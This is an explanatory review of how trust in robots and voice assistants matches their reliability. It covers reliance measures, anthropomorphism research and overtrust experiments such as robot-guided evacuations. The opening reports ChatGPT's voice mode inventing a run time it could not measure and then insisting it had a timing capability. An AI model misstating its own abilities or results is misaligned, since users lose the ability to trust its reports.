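# Matching trust to reliability in robots and voice assistants

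## What does it mean for trust to match reliability, and how is the match measured?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. Research on it developed around aviation, shipping and factory control, where operators had to decide when to leave a task to automatic equipment. Many robots, voice assistants and conversational AI systems also have a face, a body, a natural voice or a friendly manner. People weigh these human-like cues when they judge a machine, although the cues may not indicate how often it is right. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for the underlying habit of attributing human traits or a mind to a machine.

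In a clip that circulated in April 2026, for example, a TikTok user known as Husk told ChatGPT's voice mode that he was going out to run a mile and asked it to time him. He returned about five seconds later, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT's Timer Limitation* (2026), and it gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on a podcast that the voice model cannot start a timer and called this a "known issue" that would take a year to fix. When Husk played Altman's remark to the assistant, its reply included "I definitely have a time capability," according to Gizmodo.

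That exchange involves three separate things: how reliable the system is, how much the person trusts it, and what the person does with its answer.

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions, and it can vary a good deal with those conditions. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, tested three voice assistants on 20 false news claims, each phrased three ways, for 60 prompts per assistant. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood 13 times, Google's Gemini Live 14 times, and Amazon's Alexa+ never. ChatGPT Voice's results varied by subject, as it repeated none of the false health claims but a third of the foreign disinformation. The auditors counted a refusal as a pass, so Alexa+'s score shows only that it never repeated a falsehood, not that it answered every question correctly. All three assistants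 speak in generated voices, and a listener who went by sound alone would have had little to tell them apart.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose vocabulary much later work has adopted, defines trust as a person's attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice or leaving the autopilot on. To connect the two, Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Other writers define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable, or even as being vulnerable. Lee and See argue against this because it confuses trust with workload, self-confidence and everything else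 that affects what people do.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

Some sociologists doubt that the word trust applies to robots. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) present their case in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance*. Trust between people involves mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, a willingness to submit to the other's judgement, and claims that each side can make on the other. A robot can disappoint someone by breaking down, but it cannot betray them, so on this view people only rely on robots. Wacquez and colleagues then look for common ground, partly because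 people react to a robot's failures much as they react to a breach of trust. The dispute matters less for matching, because people have expectations of robots, whatever we call them, and those expectations can be too high or too low. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that an approachable shape can set expectations before a robot has demonstrated anything. They use trustworthiness for the system and trust for the person, which is a useful distinction because a maker can raise either one without changing the other.

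### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust equals capability along the diagonal, and calibration is how closely trust follows that line. Points above the line are overtrust, and points below it are undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. For example, someone who entered Husk's 10 minutes and 12 seconds in a running log would be well into overtrust.

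Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose that an assistant answers 95% of cooking questions and 55% of legal questions correctly, and that a user expects it to be right 75% of the time on both. The user's trust is accurate when averaged over the two subjects, but it is 20 points too low for cooking and 20 points too high for law, where the error could cost money.

Specificity describes what trust attaches to, and it has two forms. Functional specificity means that a person trusts some functions of a system more than others, as their performance warrants. A ChatGPT user with high functional specificity might let the voice translate a conversation but never let it time a run. The gap between such functions can remain after an upgrade. OpenAI released a newer flagship voice model that was, by most accounts, better at live translation, but Gizmodo reported that it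 still failed one of Husk's simple tests. Temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment, as when someone lets a delivery robot cross the road alone on a dry day but walks beside it in snow.

People differ in how closely their trust follows reliability, and a trusting disposition is a poor predictor of whose trust will be misplaced. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially as the automation got better or worse, while others' barely changed. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of its failures and the others caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility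 worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Misplaced trust does harm through people's behaviour, and Parasuraman and Riley named the two main failures in 1997. Misuse is overreliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how it will affect people's performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

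False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because they lead people to ignore the alarm. Designers often cause them by forgetting how rare the fault is. A hypothetical alarm might catch every fault but also go off by mistake in 1% of checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, a thousand checks will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who ignores this alarm may seem stubborn but is right that most of its warnings are false, and will eventually miss a real fault.

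How a person should trust a machine also depends on whether its errors have a pattern. If the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and Schemmer and colleagues accept earlier automation researchers' conclusion that people should always follow whichever does better on average, the person or the machine. An operator who is right half the time should therefore always defer to automation that is right 99% of the time. If the errors are systematic, a person who has learned that a voice assistant cannot keep time can overrule it on that and follow it elsewhere, and the pair may then do better than either would alone. Calibrating trust to average reliability suits random errors, but when errors have a pattern, resolution and specificity matter most, and the match has to be measured case by case.

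### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale after finishing a task, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." The second statement seems poorly suited to a program that classifies text, and a friendly manner might change its rating even if the program's accuracy stayed the same.

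Even a good questionnaire measures only an overall impression, but people decide whether to rely on a system case by case, and factors other than trust affect those decisions. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but run out of time, and others who find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. People who are sure of their own answer may also decline advice from a source they rate highly. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have a low opinion of a system but have to rely on it anyway. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

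In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But the self-ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used the system's explanations. A questionnaire result is therefore evidence of people's attitudes, but only weak evidence of how those people will act on a voice assistant's answers.

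### Two shares that measure appropriate reliance

Watching behaviour brings its own trap. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions the user changed to match the system's ÷ decisions on which the two disagreed at first

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so a person who obeys a system that is always wrong scores 100% on both. Researchers want to know whether people follow a system when it is correct and override it when it is wrong, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) observe that people often cannot do this.

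Schemmer and colleagues measure the match by asking for every answer twice, a method they take from research on how people use human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then keeps or changes the answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences. The researchers keep the four in which the person and the AI disagree at first. They set aside the other four because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also explains, when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

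| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final answer | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two shares summarise the table:

Relative AI reliance = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right

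Relative self-reliance = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they should. Each runs from 0 to 100%. Scoring 100% on both is a theoretical ideal, because people have no cues for spotting random errors.

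In the experiment that introduced the measure, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the classifier's verdict. With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from about 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed close to 70%. Trust ratings hardly differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a study that measured only trust ratings would have found no effect. The rise in relative AI reliance is only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and needs to be replicated. People with higher trust ratings switched to right advice a little more often and held firm against wrong advice a little less often, so whether a higher trust score is good or bad depends on how reliable the advice was.

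The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice would be right on exactly half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. A participant whose trust matched the classifier's general accuracy would therefore have overtrusted it on those reviews.

The method has drawbacks. A person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may explain why so few of their participants switched. It also needs a first answer, and someone who asks a voice assistant to time a run has none to give. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a decision both before and after the advice. Researchers agree less on what to count. Ten of the 22 experiments use the two shares or close relatives. Another ten follow an older convention, which counts people as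 over-relying if they start out wrong, hear the same wrong answer from the AI and stick to it, even though the advice may have changed nothing. The older convention is too harsh, but the two shares leave such cases out altogether, and a confident voice that confirms a mistaken guess may stop the person from checking it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the two shares can reveal about a human-like cue. Suppose people write down their own answers to yes-or-no questions before asking an assistant, and they disagree with the assistant on 50 questions. Since each question has only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Suppose the assistant is right in 30 of them and the people are right in 20.

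With a plain synthetic voice, people switch 60% of the time when they should and hold firm 60% of the time when they should, which gives 18 + 12 = 30 correct final answers. Now suppose the same assistant gives the same answers in a warm, human-sounding voice, and people go along with it more readily. They switch 80% of the time when they should, but hold firm only 40% of the time when they should. The total rises to 24 + 8 = 32, so the human-like voice seems to have helped.

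Now suppose the assistant gets worse, so that it is right in 20 of the 50 disagreements and the person is right in 30, but people's habits stay the same.

| | Plain voice | Human-like voice |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Correct answers when the AI is right in 30 of 50 | 18 + 12 = 30 | 24 + 8 = 32 |
| Correct answers when the AI is right in 20 of 50 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 16 + 12 = 28 |

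The human-like voice, which increased the number of correct answers by two before, reduces it by two with this poorer assistant. A person who ignored the assistant completely would have got 30 right, more than they would have got by using it with the human-like voice.

If the assistant is right in A of the 50 disagreements, the human-like voice adds 0.2 × A correct answers and takes away 0.2 × (50 − A), so it helps when A is above 25 and harms when A is below. The break-even point depends on how much the voice increases acceptance of both right and wrong advice. If it weakened people's resistance to wrong advice by only 10 points instead of 20, it would help whenever A was 17 or more. A cue that raises reliance equally for right and wrong advice therefore helps when the system is right more often than the listener on the questions where they disagree, and harms when it is right less often.

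The human-like voice has not made people better at judging the advice. With the plain voice, they follow right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. With the human-like voice, the figures are 80% and 60%, so the gap is still 20 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. The example shows why this is useful, since the voice changed only how often people follow the AI. Single-number measures such as the switch fraction miss this. The switch fraction rises by 20 points with both the better assistant (52% to 72%) and the poorer one (48% to 68%), so the rise doesn't show whether the voice is helping or harming.

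A similar result has appeared with written explanations instead of voices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding natural-language explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice was not detectably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice, and participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). This doesn't prove that the two effects were equal, but it means the gain is not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, and the paper warns against reading it that way.

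## Why do people read competence into a face, a voice or a friendly manner?

Psychologists and roboticists have several explanations for why a face or a voice changes what people expect of a machine. These explanations differ on which people respond, whether the response fades with experience, and whether it affects judgements of ability at all. They are easier to compare using a distinction that Phillips and de Visser (2026) draw in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. The paper separates the features a designer builds into a machine to imitate a person from the anthropomorphism that occurs in the observer, which much of the research conflates. For example, a visitor may see a lot of personality in a robot when the engineer who built it sees none.

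### Social habits that run by themselves

The "computers are social actors" account comes from the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argue that the human brain evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, so even weak social cues from a machine trigger the habits people use with one another. Their participants didn't believe the machines were human, so Reeves and Nass don't call this anthropomorphism, which they define as a sincere belief that an object is human. People can overcome the response by thinking, as a frightened cinemagoer does by repeating that it's only a movie, but this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call the responses mindless and review experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers.

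These claims lead to testable predictions. Simple technology should be enough to produce the response, experts should show it as much as novices do, and it should not fade with experience. Asking people about it should reveal little, since they don't notice themselves responding this way.

In a 1994 experiment, a desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students evaluated the computer on the same machine and others on an identical one in the next room. The first group rated it more favorably, averaging 5.6 on the study's index against 4.5 for the second, much as people are kinder about a person's work when that person is the one asking. The computer used only text and referred to itself as "this computer", never "I".

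That experiment compared two groups of ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and the original scripts and found no politeness effect, with both groups averaging 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty, since hardly anyone in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially. Later studies tended to find the effect with technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, but not with more familiar machines. If that explanation is right, people will respond less socially to today's chatbots and robots as they become familiar.

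Heyselaar also suggests that, because people now assume computers share data, participants may have expected the first computer to see what they typed into the second and so been polite on both. The scores fit this explanation rather well, since both groups scored close to the polite group of 1994 and well above the frank one. But the ratings came from different students almost 30 years apart, so they can't settle the matter. Being polite to a text-only desktop is also different from believing what a talking assistant says about tax.

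Other researchers have revised the account instead of dropping it. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a version in which people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people. Owners would then bring the expectations they formed with earlier assistants to a new one, whether or not those expectations suited it.

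### Why some people see a mind and others don't

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed the three-factor theory in 2007 to explain this variation. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* restates the three factors under their technical names.

Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about humans and applies to something that resembles one. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's work, explains that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to bring a human to mind. Knowledge of machines makes this less likely. Phillips and de Visser point out that someone familiar with robot design may realise that a robot doesn't see with its eyes, which are there to put people at ease.

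Effectance motivation is the need to understand, predict and control our surroundings. When a machine is hard to predict, people explain its behavior by attributing intentions and feelings to it. In an example from Phillips and de Visser, a robot moves away as a person approaches. One observer might think it is frightened, another that it is politely making room.

Sociality motivation, the need for company, makes lonely people readier to see social qualities in a machine. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) links how people think about each other to both this need and the need to predict behavior, since they want to get close to friends and need to anticipate enemies.

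This theory predicts that the same assistant will seem more human to a lonely or puzzled user than to a contented engineer, a difference the social-actor account does not easily explain. It also implies that erratic behaviour could make a machine seem more like a person, so some errors would strengthen the impression they ought to weaken. But the theory does not explain why people who see a mind in a machine should assume that the mind is competent.

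### Does warmth spread to competence?

One answer is that people's judgement of one trait affects their judgement of another. Social psychologists hold that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence, and *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) notes that the two judgements normally rest on different evidence. People infer competence from how well someone does a task, and warmth from signs of good intentions. If they also infer competence from warmth, a friendly assistant will seem more accurate than a brusque one that gives the same answers.

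There is better evidence that competence makes a machine seem warmer than that warmth makes it seem more competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, each at three levels. Going from the least to the most competent version raised ratings of competence by about 3 points and ratings of warmth by about 0.9. The paper lists only the competence levels, not the warmth levels, as affecting perceived competence. But in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), making an AI manager's face look more competent did not reliably change how warm people thought it was.

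A friendly manner could raise trust without making the machine seem more competent, because people also trust those who seem to mean well. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which warmth affected trust in AI more than competence did, and nudged people towards accepting an AI's answer when they were unsure.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, examined these kinds of trust separately. They showed 270 Reddit users a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines beside an AI assistant's panel. The panel performed either one function or three, and either gave a reason for its output or didn't. People found the assistant more versatile when it performed three functions, but neither the number of functions nor the presence of a reason reliably changed how intelligent or trustworthy they found it.

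Participants who found the assistant more person-like also tended to think that it had their interests at heart, with a standardised coefficient of 0.335 (zero would mean no association). The coefficients for its perceived ability (0.015) and perceived integrity (0.071) were not reliably different from zero. All three figures allow for how intelligent each participant thought the assistant was.

Adjusting for perceived intelligence may hide part of the answer. Mao and colleagues assume that seeming intelligent makes an assistant seem person-like. If seeming person-like also makes an assistant seem more intelligent, and therefore more able, the adjustment removes that route from human-likeness to perceived ability. Multiplying the two links on the route (0.393 × 0.651) gives an association of about 0.26, which is not negligible. Mao and colleagues also did not vary how human the assistant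 looked, so their experiment can't show what effect a face or a voice would have had.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, varied the human-like cues of a simulated investment adviser consulted by 1,256 people. The adviser appeared as a computer image or a human photo, was named "bot#156" or "David", and wrote in a machine-like or a friendly style. On a seven-point scale of perceived human-likeness, the friendly style added 0.29, the photo 0.20 and the name 0.01. Trust did not differ reliably between the eight versions, but participants who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more. Perceived human-likeness had a correlation of 0.39 with trust in the adviser's competence and 0.59 with trust in its goodwill. This agrees with the Reddit result that seeming human is more closely linked to seeming kind than to seeming able.

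Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues work by making the adviser seem more human. That may be true, but their cues were too weak to test it. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by only 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the 0.59 correlation between human-likeness and trust in the adviser's goodwill were entirely causal, that trust would rise by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and an experiment of this size would miss a difference that small more than half the time. The correlations could also arise because some people give generous ratings to everything.

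The study mainly examined how risky people thought it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation. Participants who saw the adviser as more human trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence saw less risk. This indirect link was strongest among people who said they knew little about finance, who are also least able to check the advice. Among those who rated their own knowledge highly, seeing the adviser as more human was also associated with *greater* perceived risk, by enough to outweigh the reduction linked to trust. Across the whole sample, perceived human-likeness and perceived risk had a slight positive correlation of 0.10, so seeing the adviser as more human did not simply go with feeling safer.

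Giving a device a body does not guarantee that people will see it as competent. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) hypothesized that a robot would seem more human-like, warmer and more competent than a tablet or a smart speaker. The speaker scored highest on competence, at 5.68, compared with 5.40 for the robot and 5.24 for the tablet, though only the difference between the speaker and the tablet was statistically reliable.

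### Appearance as a promise of ability

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-invented the Roomba vacuum cleaner, treats a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do and how smart it is. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, he expects people to reject a robot that falls short. On this view, which doesn't depend on warmth, people who judge ability from looks are making a reasonable guess from the evidence they have. *Three Laws of Robot Design*, an essay from Robust.AI, where Brooks works, adds that much of this evidence comes from science fiction, so people expect a robot to do almost anything a person can. A Roomba, which looks like a thick plate, doesn't raise that expectation.

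Brooks's rule predicts that people will stop using a robot that promises too much. This holds for failures that people can see. If a humanoid drops a cup, the people who see it will lower their opinion of the robot. But when a voice assistant fluently gives the wrong year for a treaty, the listener may never be disappointed, because they don't find out that the answer was wrong.

Some human-like features are good evidence of what a robot can do, because they perform the function people associate with them. Fingers that close around objects are good evidence that a robot can grasp, and a head that turns to point its cameras shows people where the robot is looking. But painted eyes cannot see, and a natural voice is evidence of good speech synthesis, not of factual accuracy. Looks can mislead people about touch as well. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that even a robot that looks soft may hit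 someone hard if it moves fast or carries a lot of momentum.

A feature that passes the test supports trust in one function only. A working hand is a reason to let the robot carry the shopping, but not to take its advice on medication. Even for carrying, the hand doesn't show how reliable the robot is, since one robot might drop one cup in five and another with identical hands one in five hundred.

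### When almost human is worse

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more the more human-like the robots are, but only up to a point. He suggested that an almost human figure strikes people as eerie, so their liking for it falls sharply and recovers only when the figure is indistinguishable from a person. This dip is called the "uncanny valley". Mori based the idea on personal experience and conjecture, not data.

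Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since examined the uncanny valley, and they appear to disagree. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combines 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots, either in person or in photos and videos. Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale. The analysis found no drop in liking, but it could hardly have detected one, because almost no robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness. A third of the ratings were of one model, NAO, a small plastic humanoid that is obviously a robot. Human-likeness also explained only about 5% of the variation in liking.

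*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 247 results from 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect, of about one standard deviation. Many of the studies made their own eerie figures, for instance by blending two images or distorting a face until it no longer looked real. Distorted faces produced the biggest effect, at 1.46 standard deviations, but they are poor evidence about products. Studies that used existing robots, androids and animated characters also averaged 1.20, so the effect isn't just a result of image editing.

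The two findings are compatible. Most robots that people have rated so far are on the rising part of Mori's curve, where a more human look makes them more likeable. The uncanny valley is a risk for realistic androids with silicone skin and eyelashes.

Both analyses mainly concern liking and eeriness, and there is much less evidence that these reactions affect trust. Reani and colleagues cite a banking experiment in which perceived risk followed a valley-like pattern as the agent's appearance became more human, and Diel and colleagues mention one study that linked the effect to trusting behaviour. If dislike does reduce trust, people might not use an android that does its job well because its skin looks wrong. This would be undertrust caused by the same habit of judging a machine by its looks.

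## Does a human-like body make people follow a robot more than its record warrants?

People's ratings of how likable or eerie a robot is don't show what they will do when it tells them where to go. Over roughly the past ten years, a few American laboratories have studied this by staging emergencies. Their best-known experiment used a robot that barely resembled a person.

### A guide robot that had lost its way

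Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research platform, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Its most human-like feature was a pair of white "arms" used as pointers.

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, each followed the robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know what the study was about. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers he took it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice before it arrived. For several others the robot stopped, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Once the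 volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. They did so despite the common habit of leaving a building by a familiar entrance, sometimes passing a nearby emergency exit to reach it.

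Ubergizmo (2016), a gadget blog, reports that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two more stayed in the room. If those last two count as not following the robot, the rate falls from 26 out of 26 to 26 out of 28, or 93%. Only about 13 of the followers had seen the robot do badly. If 80% of people would follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still all follow it about one time in 18.

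Following the robot was not obviously foolish. There was smoke in the hallway, the robot was pointing to a real exit, and a guide robot might have had information about where the fire was. It had proved bad at finding a meeting room, but that is a related skill, not the same one. The researchers still worried that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it make mistakes, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

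Small follow-up trials tested other kinds of failure, and only an obvious error during the emergency itself made people question the robot. In one trial, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Some people went where it pointed, and most did not take the safe way out, the way they had come in.

Later work at Penn State also found a high rate. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes an experiment in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% went with it. But Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions a 2015 evacuation trial by another team in which only about 12% of the evacuees followed a robot. That trial was based on a model of crowd movement,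 and people in a crowd may follow one another instead of the robot.

These experiments show that people can rely far too much on a robot without a human-like body. But none of them compared a human-like robot with a plain one, so they can't show what effect such a body has.

### Random advice about a missile strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 558 people in total, that varied the robot's body. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which kind it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.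 The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

The robot disagreed with the participant at random half the time, whatever the right answer was, and nobody learned during the task whether any answer had been correct. The design resembles the method Schemmer and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance.

In the first experiment, 66 people sat with a life-size humanoid that talked, gestured and moved its face, and 69 saw the same robot projected on a screen. People kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed and reversed it 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy after a disagreement fell to 53.8%, slightly above chance. People rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but it did not change their decisions any more often.

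The second experiment put 423 people online with one of three agents:

| Agent | Number of people | Answers reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The same humanoid, animated, with speech, face and gestures | 146 | 67.9% |
| A motionless machine with a camera that spoke the same words | 139 | 68.9% |
| The same machine, silent during the task, with its opinion in a text box | 138 | 65.1% |

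Participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but accuracy after a disagreement with the robot fell to 41.3%, worse than guessing. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), says that about two thirds of people let the robot change their minds. The paper instead reports that two thirds of disagreements ended in a reversal, so a typical participant changed their answer in some rounds and kept it in others.

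The paper's summary reports modestly greater trust in the most human-like agent than in the least. The gap is 2.8 percentage points, or one extra reversal in about 36 disagreements. The machine with no human features except its speech did at least as well as the humanoid, so the small gain seems to come from talking and responding, with no apparent contribution from the body. Holbrook and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They also suggest that people judge whether an agent suits the task, and that a face might matter more if the task were reading someone's intentions instead of sorting images.

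How far did people overtrust the robot? If the person is right with probability p and the robot with probability r on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, then

Chance that the robot is right when the two disagree = r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

With p at 0.65 and a robot that guesses (r = 0.5), this comes to 35%. People who switched in two thirds of the disagreements therefore followed the robot far more than its reliability warranted. But they didn't know it was guessing, and they rated it as more capable at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). If the robot had been right 85% of the time, the same formula would give 75%, and switching would have been the better choice.

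Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed something wrong with an agent that contradicted them half the time. That would have been hard to notice, because a person who is right 65% of the time would disagree with an 85% accurate robot in about 4.7 rounds out of 12, and participants saw six disagreements. Participants had no record of the robot's accuracy, and they guessed favorably about its ability even though it had introduced itself as fallible. The guess hardly depended on how human it looked. Average ratings of intelligence were 4.00 for the humanoid, 4.17 for the talking machine and 3.97 for the silent one, with no reliable difference between them.

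### Two robots in a burning building

The strongest evidence that a human-like body matters comes from a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. The Korean news report *Three in Five Ignored the Exit and Headed into the Flames on a Robot's Word* (Hong, 2026) gives the main figures.

In a virtual-reality experiment with about 300 students, 69% of those told to follow a humanoid robot in an emergency did so, compared with 49% of those with a non-humanoid robot. The students entered a detailed copy of the real laboratory and faced either a fire, with heat and the smell of smoke, or a shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass. Before the emergency, the robot had twice taken a wrong turn and admitted it. Even so, 59% of those it told to follow went with it past safe exits or hiding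 places and towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot lost power instead, every participant escaped or hid.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe an earlier version of the method, which covered only the shooting. Participants first toured a peaceful building, where the robot reminded them that they could go anywhere, told them that any visible exit would work, and gave them two minutes to explore. The researchers included this step so that nobody could later say they thought the simulation required them to follow the robot. In the second building the robot made its two wrong turns, and a few minutes later the shots began. Simulated students ran out through nearby exits while the robot advised hiding and then headed for a distant exit near the gunman. For a comparison group, the robot announced the emergency and switched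 itself off.

If the 2026 study kept that arrangement, the people who all reached safety were a separate group with no robot to follow in the crisis. Their results show that participants took the danger seriously and could find safety by themselves, so the 59% went towards the danger because of the robot.

The 20-point gap between the two guides is large but imprecise. If each robot led about 100 people, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 33 points. The comparison also involves only two robots, and a humanoid may differ from a less human-like robot in height, movement and how easy it is to keep in view, any of which could affect who follows it. Participants who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow, but this correlation doesn't show whether a body that makes people like a robot more also makes them more likely to follow it.

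Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) stresses, as Hong does, that people had watched the robot get lost and admit it. These accounts of the study give no figure for a robot that made no mistakes, so we can't tell how many more people would have followed it without the two wrong turns. The mistakes may have put some people off, since *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports from a brain study that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid.

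### Do people choose alike in a headset and in a real corridor?

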